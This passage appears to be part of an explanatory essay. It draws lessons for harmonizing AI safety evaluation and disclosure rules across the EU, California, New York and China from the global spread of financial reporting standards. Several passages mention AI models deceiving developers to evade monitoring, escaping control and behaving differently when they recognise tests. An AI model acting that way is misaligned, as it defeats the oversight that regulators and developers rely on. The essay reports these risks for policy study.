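# What the global spread of financial reporting standards teaches about harmonizing AI safety rules

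## How companies report their finances and who sets the rules

Financial reporting standards are the rules on how a company must measure and present its profit, assets and debts. Each country used to have its own set, known as its generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. Since 1973 private bodies based in London have written an international set, now called International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Most governments now require listed companies, meaning those whose shares or bonds trade on an exchange, to use it. The United States does not, and American companies still report under US GAAP. The international rules spread without a treaty, and the bodies that wrote them had no power to make companies follow them. This history is of interest to people working on AI safety because governments have begun to write rules on how developers of advanced AI should test their models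 for dangers and report the results, and those rules differ from place to place.

### From the company to its readers

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, in full at least once a year. Under IFRS, these consist of a balance sheet of what the company owns and owes, a statement of income, a statement of changes in the owners' stake, a statement of cash flows, and notes that explain the figures. Many of the figures depend on estimates, such as how many years a machine will last or how many customers will never pay, and managers whose bonuses depend on profit have a reason to be optimistic. Accounting standards limit how far they can do this, and also settle questions on which honest people would disagree.

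Esterer, McGeachin and colleagues (2026), in *International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) and International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) Technical Update*, gave the example of a power company whose price regulator lets it recover its costs from customers, but with a delay. The company spends 120 in the first year and 100 in the second, and it bills customers 100 and then 120. If it counts only what it billed, it reports a loss of 20 followed by a profit of 20, and an investor might think the managers had a bad year and then a good one. Under IFRS 20, a standard that the IASB issued in May 2026 and that takes effect in 2029, the company records an asset of 20 in the first year, because it already has the right to add that sum to later bills. Its profit is then zero in both years, although its cash flows and customers are the same under either method.

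The company then pays an outside accounting firm, the auditor, to examine the statements. The auditor tests a sample of the records and gives an opinion on whether the statements fairly present the company's position under a named standard. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, that the statements contain no material error, meaning one large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditing has its own international standards. *International Standards* (2024), a survey by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), found that over 90% of the jurisdictions where IFAC has members used them at the end of 2023.

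A public authority backs up the auditor. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews companies' filings and can demand corrections or take offenders to court. Other countries have equivalents of varying strength. The IASB writes the international standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them, so it depends on these national regulators. In *Financial reporting in a fragmenting world*, Andreas Barckow (2025), who chaired the board until June 2026, warned that political pressure for deregulation could weaken enforcement and make companies' reports less credible.

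Investors and lenders are at the end of the chain. Investors use the statements to decide whether to buy a company's shares and at what price. Banks write accounting figures into their loan contracts, so a company whose debt climbs past an agreed multiple of its profit may have to renegotiate or repay early. A company with poor or doubtful accounts therefore pays more to raise money, and Esterer and colleagues list this "market discipline" as the investors' part in the system. This discipline has limits because investors don't rely on the statements alone. When the IASB's staff asked investors, including equity analysts in 22 long conversations, how they judge things like software and brands, most said they combined several sources, typically using the financial statements as a starting point or a check on what they already thought.

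### Why countries' rules differed

Before the international standards took hold, a company that operated in several countries had to learn each country's accounting rules in detail, and so did its investors. The differences could be large enough to turn a profit under one country's standards into a loss under another's, according to *Why global accounting standards* from the IFRS Foundation, the private, not-for-profit organization that houses the IASB. The rules differed because each country's accounting had developed to serve particular local purposes.

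Tax was one of them. In Germany a company's published accounts traditionally formed the basis of its tax return, so reporting a lower profit also reduced its tax. American law created a narrower link between accounts and tax. Suppose a dealer buys a barrel of oil for $60 and later an identical one for $80, then sells one for $100. If the dealer treats the older barrel as the one sold, the profit is $40. If the dealer treats the newer one as sold, a method called "last in, first out" or LIFO, the profit is $20 and the tax bill is smaller. US tax law allows LIFO on the tax return only if the company also uses it in its reports to shareholders. IFRS bans LIFO, so switching to IFRS would raise some American companies' tax bills.

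Accounting rules also depended on where companies usually got their money. German and Japanese companies traditionally relied on a few banks, which could ask for whatever information they wanted and often had a seat on the company's board. Published accounts were less important there, and served mainly to protect lenders by keeping reported profit low, which limited the dividends that owners could take out. British and American companies raised more of their money from scattered shareholders who had no private access and relied mainly on the published accounts, so the rules developed around what an outsider would want to know.

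Who wrote the rules depended on a country's legal tradition. In France the state issued a national chart of accounts that set the categories companies had to use. In Britain the law required a "true and fair view" and left much of the detail to the accountancy profession.

All this made the rules hard to change, since a new accounting standard could affect tax revenue and creditors' rights as well as the reports themselves. One way around this was to change the rules only for consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company and its subsidiaries as if they were one business. Tax authorities mostly assess individual companies, so a government could require international standards for the group's accounts and keep its own rules for the individual companies' accounts.

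### The international standards

Professional accountancy bodies from ten countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC) in June 1973. Its International Accounting Standards (IAS) were not binding, although many national standard-setters drew on them. In 2000 IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, endorsed the standards. The independent IASB replaced the committee in 2001. It took over the existing IAS, some of which remain in force under their old numbers, and called its new standards IFRS. The European Union took the largest single step toward wider use by requiring its listed companies to apply the standards in their consolidated accounts from 2005, and many other countries followed.

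In his farewell speech as chair, Barckow (2026) described the rules these countries adopted as the work of different people over 50 years, with exceptions, optional treatments and even inconsistencies. He said some requirements exist only because the board needed them to finish a standard or win acceptance for it.

The present reach of IFRS is easy to overstate. The IFRS Foundation keeps a profile of each jurisdiction, and the IFRS Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards by jurisdiction* now covers 170 of them. That is the number of profiles and not of adopters, for the United States and China are both on the list. For the number that require the standards, the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives "more than 140". A fuller breakdown, from April 2018, is in the IFRS Foundation's *Who uses IFRS Standards* (2018):

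| Position in April 2018 | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Require IFRS for all or most domestic listed companies and financial institutions | 144 | All EU members, Australia, South Korea |
| Permit IFRS | 12 | Japan, Switzerland |
| Require IFRS for financial institutions only | 1 | Uzbekistan |
| In the process of adopting IFRS or moving national rules towards them | 2 | Thailand, Indonesia |
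| Use national or regional standards | 7 | United States, China, India |

In 2018, 156 of the 166 jurisdictions profiled by the IFRS Foundation required or permitted IFRS. The 144 that required it included 18 with no stock exchange, such as Afghanistan and Gambia, where the requirement applied to banks and other financial institutions. That leaves 126 where it applied to listed companies. According to the Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards around the world* (2018), the 144 produced $35 trillion of the world's $76 trillion output. Their share was only 47% because the United States, China, Japan and India were all outside the group. The Foundation based these counts largely on what national bodies reported to it, and it has an interest in a high number. Still, the totals of 144 in 2018 and "more than 140" in 2026 suggest that the spread had mostly ended by 2018.

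### Adoption, convergence and recognition

Harmonization means any reduction in the differences between jurisdictions' rules, whether or not the rules end up identical. Countries have dealt with those differences in several ways, and people often use the terms for these approaches loosely.

Adoption is the most complete way to take up international standards. A jurisdiction makes them its own rules, as Australia, Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea did almost word for word. Under the strict test in Deloitte's *The global reach of IFRS is expanding*, companies should be able to state unconditionally that they comply with IFRS as the IASB issued them. Many adopting countries have fallen slightly short of that.

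In convergence, two standard-setters keep separate rulebooks and change both to reduce the differences. The IASB and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US GAAP, began a convergence programme in 2002. They adopted the same five-step method for deciding when a company may count revenue, but many other differences remained, and according to Barckow the programme ended more than ten years ago. In China's case, almost all the changes have been on the Chinese side. Its government issued national standards in 2006 that both sides describe as "substantially converged" with IFRS, and the finance ministry keeps updating them to match. Chinese listed companies must use the national standards, and IFAC notes that they may not use IFRS itself for their statutory reports.

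Under recognition, a jurisdiction keeps its own rules but accepts reports that follow another's. The SEC does this for foreign companies that sell securities in the United States, which may file accounts under IFRS as issued by the IASB. A 2007 rule, described in the IFRS Foundation's *United States*, ended the requirement that these companies add a reconciliation, a table that restates their profit and equity under US GAAP. American companies do not have the same choice. Recognition leaves both sets of rules unchanged, so it does not strictly harmonize them, but it removes much of the cost of the difference.

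IFRS 20, the power-company standard, shows how the three differ in practice. Australia adopts, so IFRS 20 becomes a requirement there once the national board reissues it. A Chinese utility can ignore it until the finance ministry amends the Chinese rules. An American utility continues to use US GAAP, while a foreign competitor listed in New York may file accounts there that apply IFRS 20. A country that adopts therefore agrees to keep accepting changes made by a board abroad, which is a larger commitment than copying a rulebook once. The IFRS Foundation's *Adoption and copyright* recommends adopting in a single step but accepts that some jurisdictions may need to converge their local standards first.

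### The question for AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already publish documents that serve a purpose somewhat like that of a financial report. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and describe the results when they release the model. Accounting standards spread through pressure from investors and lenders, the entry rules of stock exchanges, recognition of foreign reports, adoption with national exceptions, enforcement backed by audit, and the design of the standard-setting body itself. Some of these mechanisms might also spread common standards for AI evaluations and disclosures, but each worked in accounting only under certain conditions, which AI may not meet.

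The IASB writes its standards for investors, and a company must disclose information if it could reasonably be expected to influence an investment decision. An AI safety report has other readers, including governments and members of the public who have not invested in the developer and cannot punish it for a bad report by selling its shares.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and others have already made this comparison. The accounting standard-setters have had a different concern with AI. Barckow's farewell speech was largely about AI as a tool for accountants, and he worried that junior staff who hand routine work to a machine may never develop the judgement that the work used to teach.

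## What AI safety rules now require of developers

The rules that AI developers face in December 2026 are few and recent. The most important for frontier developers are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect on 1 January 2027), and China's rules on generative AI. Other jurisdictions are adding their own. OneTrust's *Where AI Regulation Is Heading in 2026* describes a South Korean law, due to start in January 2026, that requires risk assessment and documentation for systems that affect Korean users. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mentions an Illinois law, SB 315, that starts in 2027.

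### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. It imposes heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

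A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework addresses "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also result from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

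SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, but the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. This gives cautious developers some reason to promise little. Public disclosure partly offsets that incentive. A company that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The law also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

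Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing all this meets the requirement. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

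Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or theft of weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

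Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish and report but faces no fine under that clause. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

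New York first passed a tougher law and then moved it towards California's. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Among the main changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York replaced its definition of a large developer, which had depended on computing power, with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework topics almost word for word. In accounting this would come close to adoption, except that New York copied another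 state's law and not a text written by an international body.

New York did add requirements of its own:

- A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, and the clock starts once it knows enough to reasonably believe one has happened.
- A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it.
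- Large developers share the cost of running the office, and can owe $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

Registration opened on 10 November 2026, Chip Dispatch reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported the creation of an enforcement team. The new office can also write rules that require more reports, so the two states' requirements may diverge again.

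Both laws allow limited recognition of federal rules. Each state's office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows that rule then satisfies the state's requirement too. This does not cover other states' rules or the EU's, so for now a company must report the same incident separately to California and New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would give more regulators the same information, but it wouldn't by itself remove the need for a second filing.

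### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Under Article 53, the provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to regulators on request. It must also give information to businesses that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

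Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk. Its definition covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", with no minimum number of deaths.

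A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these general duties into steps. Signing is voluntary, and some large developers signed only part of it or none, but a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
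- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each systemic risk, the signatory decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, runs evaluations, and argues in a written model report that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The signatory sends its framework and model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

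The Code's deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days if the model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

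### China

Chinese regulators instead began with what a chatbot might tell the public. Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. They have no computing threshold, so they apply to a small company with a popular chatbot but not to a laboratory with a huge unreleased model. Rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 also require services to label AI-generated content, according to OneTrust.

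Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice means most public chatbots, need a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they open. A technical document from February 2024, since turned into a national standard, explains what to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the state as well as terrorism, violence and pornography;
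- discrimination;
- commercial misconduct;
- violations of other people's rights;
- unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The document also sets pass marks. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and have people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. In a separate check, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit keeps a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. National standards of this type are formally voluntary, but officials use this one to judge filings.

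The filing stays confidential, but the regulator publishes a list of the services that have completed it. If a provider finds illegal content, it must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The Measures mostly refer to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties. Where those laws have no applicable penalty, officials can issue warnings and suspend the service. A company can't lawfully launch a chatbot of this kind until it has filed, and that restriction probably matters more to it than the fines.

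The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, is closer to the Western texts. It covers loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is not binding.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models.

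The least prescriptive bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalize what the Trump administration already does. Both bills would rely on independent organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

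None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published in June, which would have suspended state AI laws for three years. The version Obernolte introduced in July still aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. If her revision passed, it would add federal requirements to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

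President Trump also signed a voluntary agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September, which carries no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). On 3 December, each company agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

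### The four regimes compared

| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for coverage | Any general-purpose model; safety duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Any generative AI service open to the public; no computing threshold |
| Risk categories | Under the Code: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, loss of control, each on a catastrophic scale | Same as California | 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination and individual rights |
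| Public or confidential | Full reports to the AI Office; some public summaries | Framework and transparency report public; internal-use summaries confidential | Same as California, plus a public list of registered developers | Filing confidential; list of filed services public |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report illegal content to the authorities; no catastrophic-risk category |

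### One model release under each regime

Suppose a San Francisco company had revenue of $20 billion last year and has signed the whole EU Code. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one, and releases it to the public in February 2027.

The company makes its first filing long before the release, when it notifies the European Commission that the model will pass 10^25 operations. It does so within two weeks of learning this from its training plan. It also sends the AI Office its safety framework. By the release date, it sends the office the model report, prepares the technical documentation and the information for business customers, and publishes the training-content summary. Much of this material is not made public.

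In California, the company already has its framework on its website. On release day it publishes a system card that includes the required summaries of its risk assessments and also serves as the transparency report. The same two documents satisfy New York's rules if the framework meets the state's slightly stricter wording, which requires a description "in detail". New York also requires the company to file the disclosure statement beforehand and pay its share of the office's costs. The company sends the internal-use summaries to each state separately.

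The large American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. To do so, this company would first have to complete the filing, which includes an application form, a report on its own security assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. Its evaluations for bioweapons or loss of control would help little, because the Chinese test covers other things.

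If thieves copy the model's weights in April and nobody is hurt, the company has five days to tell the AI Office. It does not have to report the theft to California or New York, because both laws count a theft of weights as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If instead the company finds that the model has been deceiving it to avoid monitoring, and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, it must tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers only harms that have occurred, so this discovery would not by itself trigger the EU's reporting deadline.

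The possible fines differ just as much. The Commission could fine the company up to $600 million for a serious failure, while New York's limit for a first violation is $1 million.

### Where the rules agree and where they conflict

The three Western regimes have much in common. All use computing power to decide which models need attention, and all require the developer to write its own framework, test the model against it and report serious incidents. They also share three core dangers, namely weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European policy research centre CERRE, finds that all the jurisdictions it studied, including China, have the same main policy objectives but rank them differently. These shared objectives are of limited help to a developer, since harm prevention in the Chinese test mostly means preventing harmful content.

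California's law could also move closer to other rules over time. Developers must describe how they use national and international standards, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account thresholds in international standards and federal law. Standards bodies have so far produced little that either provision could draw on.

Few of the differences force a developer to break one rule in order to obey another. A developer can comply everywhere in the West by meeting the shortest deadline and the lowest threshold, though this takes some extra paperwork. The gaps matter more for the public. EU law requires a safety review for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but SB 53 does not. A European citizen may also learn more about a model's dangers from the system card that California requires than from anything the AI Office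 releases.

A harder disagreement is over what the rules specify in advance. Accounting standards set out how a company measures its profit, and China's standard similarly sets a minimum number of test questions and a pass mark for chatbots. California, New York and the EU mostly let the developer choose the test and the acceptable result, though under the EU's Code a regulator can question those choices. Two developers can therefore comply with California's SB 53 while publishing results for the same danger from different tests with different thresholds.

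## What makes two reports comparable

Suppose one of those developers reports that its model solved 40% of a set of biology tasks, and the other reports 60% on a set of its own. A reader can't tell which model is more dangerous. The developer with the higher score may have a more capable model, but it may also have picked easier tasks or worked harder to get good answers out of the model. Two reports are comparable when a reader can tell how much of the difference between their figures comes from the things measured and how much from how each author measured them.

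Two reports can be comparable even if they use different wording or methods. Suppose two firms each buy a truck for $100,000. One wears it out in four years and the other keeps it for ten. A rule that made both firms spread the cost over five years would produce the same charge of $20,000 a year and hide the difference between them. If each firm uses the life it expects, the charges are $25,000 and $10,000, and a reader can see which firm wears out its truck faster. Reports written under different rules can also be comparable if they contain enough detail for a reader to convert one into the other.

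### One company, two results

In October 1993, Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, became the first German company to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The listing required it to restate its results under US GAAP. Its 1993 annual report, *Positioning for the future*, shows a profit of 615 million German marks (DM) under German rules and a loss of DM 1.8 billion under American rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Daimler-Benz Reports Worst Performance Since WWII* (1994) put the loss at $1.08 billion.

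The main cause was the treatment of provisions, which are amounts a company charges against this year's profit for costs it expects to pay later, such as warranty repairs. A company might earn 100 in a good year and lose 30 in the next. If its managers set aside 40 in the good year for costs that may never arise, they report a profit of 60. In the bad year they decide they don't need the 40, add it back, and report a profit of 10. Accountants call this a hidden reserve because outsiders can't see that the provision is larger than it needs to be. Under stricter rules the same company would report a profit of 100 and then a loss of 30, which gives the same two-year total of 70.

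German law allowed much larger provisions than American rules did. When Daimler-Benz removed the excess for its American readers, this added DM 5.8 billion to the owners' stake in the company, which was about DM 17.8 billion in the German accounts. By American standards, the German accounts understated the company's net worth but overstated its 1993 results.

The 1993 profit looked better partly because the company changed several of its German methods that year to bring them closer to the American ones. For example, it stopped using a legal option to set money aside for certain future expenses, and it began to base its provision for repairs on actual maintenance plans. These changes added a one-time gain of DM 2.6 billion before tax to the German result, slightly more than the whole gap of about DM 2.4 billion between the German and American results. Any part of the gain that came from reversing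 provisions American rules had never allowed could not count as profit in the American figures. Other differences pushed the figures up or down. For instance, German rules counted the gain from selling a business when the parties signed the contract, while American rules counted it only when the money arrived.

A year earlier, the choice of rules had hardly affected the group's reported profit, which for 1992 was DM 1,451 million under German rules and about DM 1.4 billion under American ones. Anyone who compared only that year might have thought the two systems equivalent. The results diverged in 1993, a bad year, which is when investors most need to know how a company is doing. Even the managers wrote that the trend that year was easier to see in their internal operating result, a loss of DM 3.3 billion, than in the German profit.

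Readers could still make sense of all this because the company published an item-by-item reconciliation of the German result to the American one. The company could do this because both sets of rules started from the same transaction records. The accountants disagreed about when to count certain costs, but they could put a figure in marks on each disagreement.

### One rulebook, several national habits

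The problem remains under a single rulebook, because IFRS leaves many choices to the company. Even without LIFO, the oil dealer who paid $60 and $80 for two barrels and sold one for $100 can report a profit of $40 by treating the older barrel as the one sold, or $30 by using the average cost.

Kvaal and Nobes (2010), in *International differences in IFRS policy choice*, examined 16 such accounting choices in the annual reports of leading companies in the five largest stock markets that used IFRS: Australia, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Although the companies shared a rulebook, their choices still depended on their home country. Where IFRS gave them an option, they tended to keep doing what they had done under their old national rules. Kvaal and Nobes (2012), in *IFRS policy changes and the continuation of national patterns of IFRS practice*, returned to the same five countries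 and found that some companies had changed their methods since the switch to IFRS, but the national patterns were still there in 2008–09.

These studies covered only large companies, and they recorded which methods the companies chose but not how much those choices changed their profits. The harm is probably smaller than in Daimler's case, because a company using IFRS has to disclose the accounting methods that matter to its figures. An analyst who knows that the oil dealer uses average cost can often estimate its profit under the other method. Nobody outside Daimler-Benz could have made such an estimate for a provision, because only the company's managers knew its true size.

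### What an evaluation score depends on

Evaluating an AI model involves many more choices than preparing a set of accounts, and some of the best evidence on how much those choices matter comes from government testing bodies. In November 2024 the European Union and nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) set up what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. China is not a member. Just before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether their scores would match.

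Two teams can give the same model the same test and get different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that on a set of school mathematics problems, the Singaporean team measured 89.9% and the American team 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how long an answer it allowed. After they fixed this, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

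On a reading test, the three teams got 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions. Evaluators call this elicitation, the effort to draw out what a model can do. As with the oil dealer's choice of method, each team made a defensible decision and reached a different number. But nobody can convert the British score into the American one by arithmetic, so someone has to run the test again.

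Tests for dangerous capabilities leave even more choices to the tester. The model often works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Its score then depends on which tools it has, how much text it may produce, and how many attempts it gets. For example, a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Its developer could honestly report either figure.

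Reports can also differ in how answers are marked. When an answer has no single correct form, another AI model often marks it. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute) describes a later exercise on agents, in which the members compared two AI judges with human markers in nine languages. The judges disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were more lenient. In the cybersecurity part, the two models under test ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The testers thought the tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

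Safeguards change what a score means. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them. An evaluation with these safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary user could get from the model, while one with them off measures what someone could get after stealing the weights or getting past the filters. A low score with safeguards on may come from a weak model or from a strong one that refused, and a reader who doesn't know the setting can't tell which.

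The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Accounting has no close equivalent, because a factory's value does not change when an auditor inspects it. Evaluators look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may notice the test without writing about it, and treats measuring this unstated awareness as an open research problem.

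A reader needs to know many of these conditions at once to interpret a result. Suppose a developer reports only that its new model broke into a simulated company network in every run it completed. The result is more alarming if the testers planted no weakness and no human helped the model. It is less alarming if nobody was defending the network, or if a setup mistake gave the model more initial access than the testers intended. If an older model never succeeded, a reader would want to know whether it had the same access before treating the difference as progress. A reader would also want to know whether the safeguards were on, how many runs did not finish, and why.

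### What the network has agreed

The network has run three joint exercises, each meant more to improve testing methods than to rank models. The first was a pilot in 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. According to NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The third, on agents, used about 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, as well as two cybersecurity tests. On the fraud and leak tasks, the highest share of safe results in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with around 99% in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversations. The two exercises covered different models and subjects, so the drop doesn't measure how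 much riskier agents are, but it suggests that a good score in conversation is poor evidence of how safely a model acts as an agent.

The network published its first guidance document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The document usefully separates how evaluators mark answers from how they get those answers out of a model. Evaluators should always mark with the same criteria and the same graders, but how they get the answers depends on the question. To learn how well a particular prompt works, they should use that prompt on every model. To learn the most that each model can do, they should look for the prompt that suits it best, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about the model's ability. As in the truck example, the principle is the same but the inputs differ.

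An evaluator who keeps changing the prompt until the score goes up may end up fitting it to the particular questions. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. The evaluator experiments on two to five questions, tunes the prompt on 70–80% of them, and uses the remaining 20–30% only once, for the final score. The guidance also recommends recording the safeguards, the reasoning effort (how long the model may think), the number of trials, and the company whose servers ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different servers. These records help readers interpret a score, roughly as notes on accounting methods help them interpret a profit figure.

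The document covers only part of what AI safety rules need, namely existing tests of ability that are marked automatically. It excludes agents, attempts to get round safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. Those are a large part of what frontier developers' safety frameworks have to cover. Members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

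The guidance is also voluntary, though it may gain some legal force indirectly. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories' evaluations to be reproducible and valid but doesn't set out every step, so a regulator could look to the network for the detail. A common report format would also make reports easier to compare. At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the network's members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that they could not agree on how flexible a report template should be.

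### Perplexity as a common yardstick

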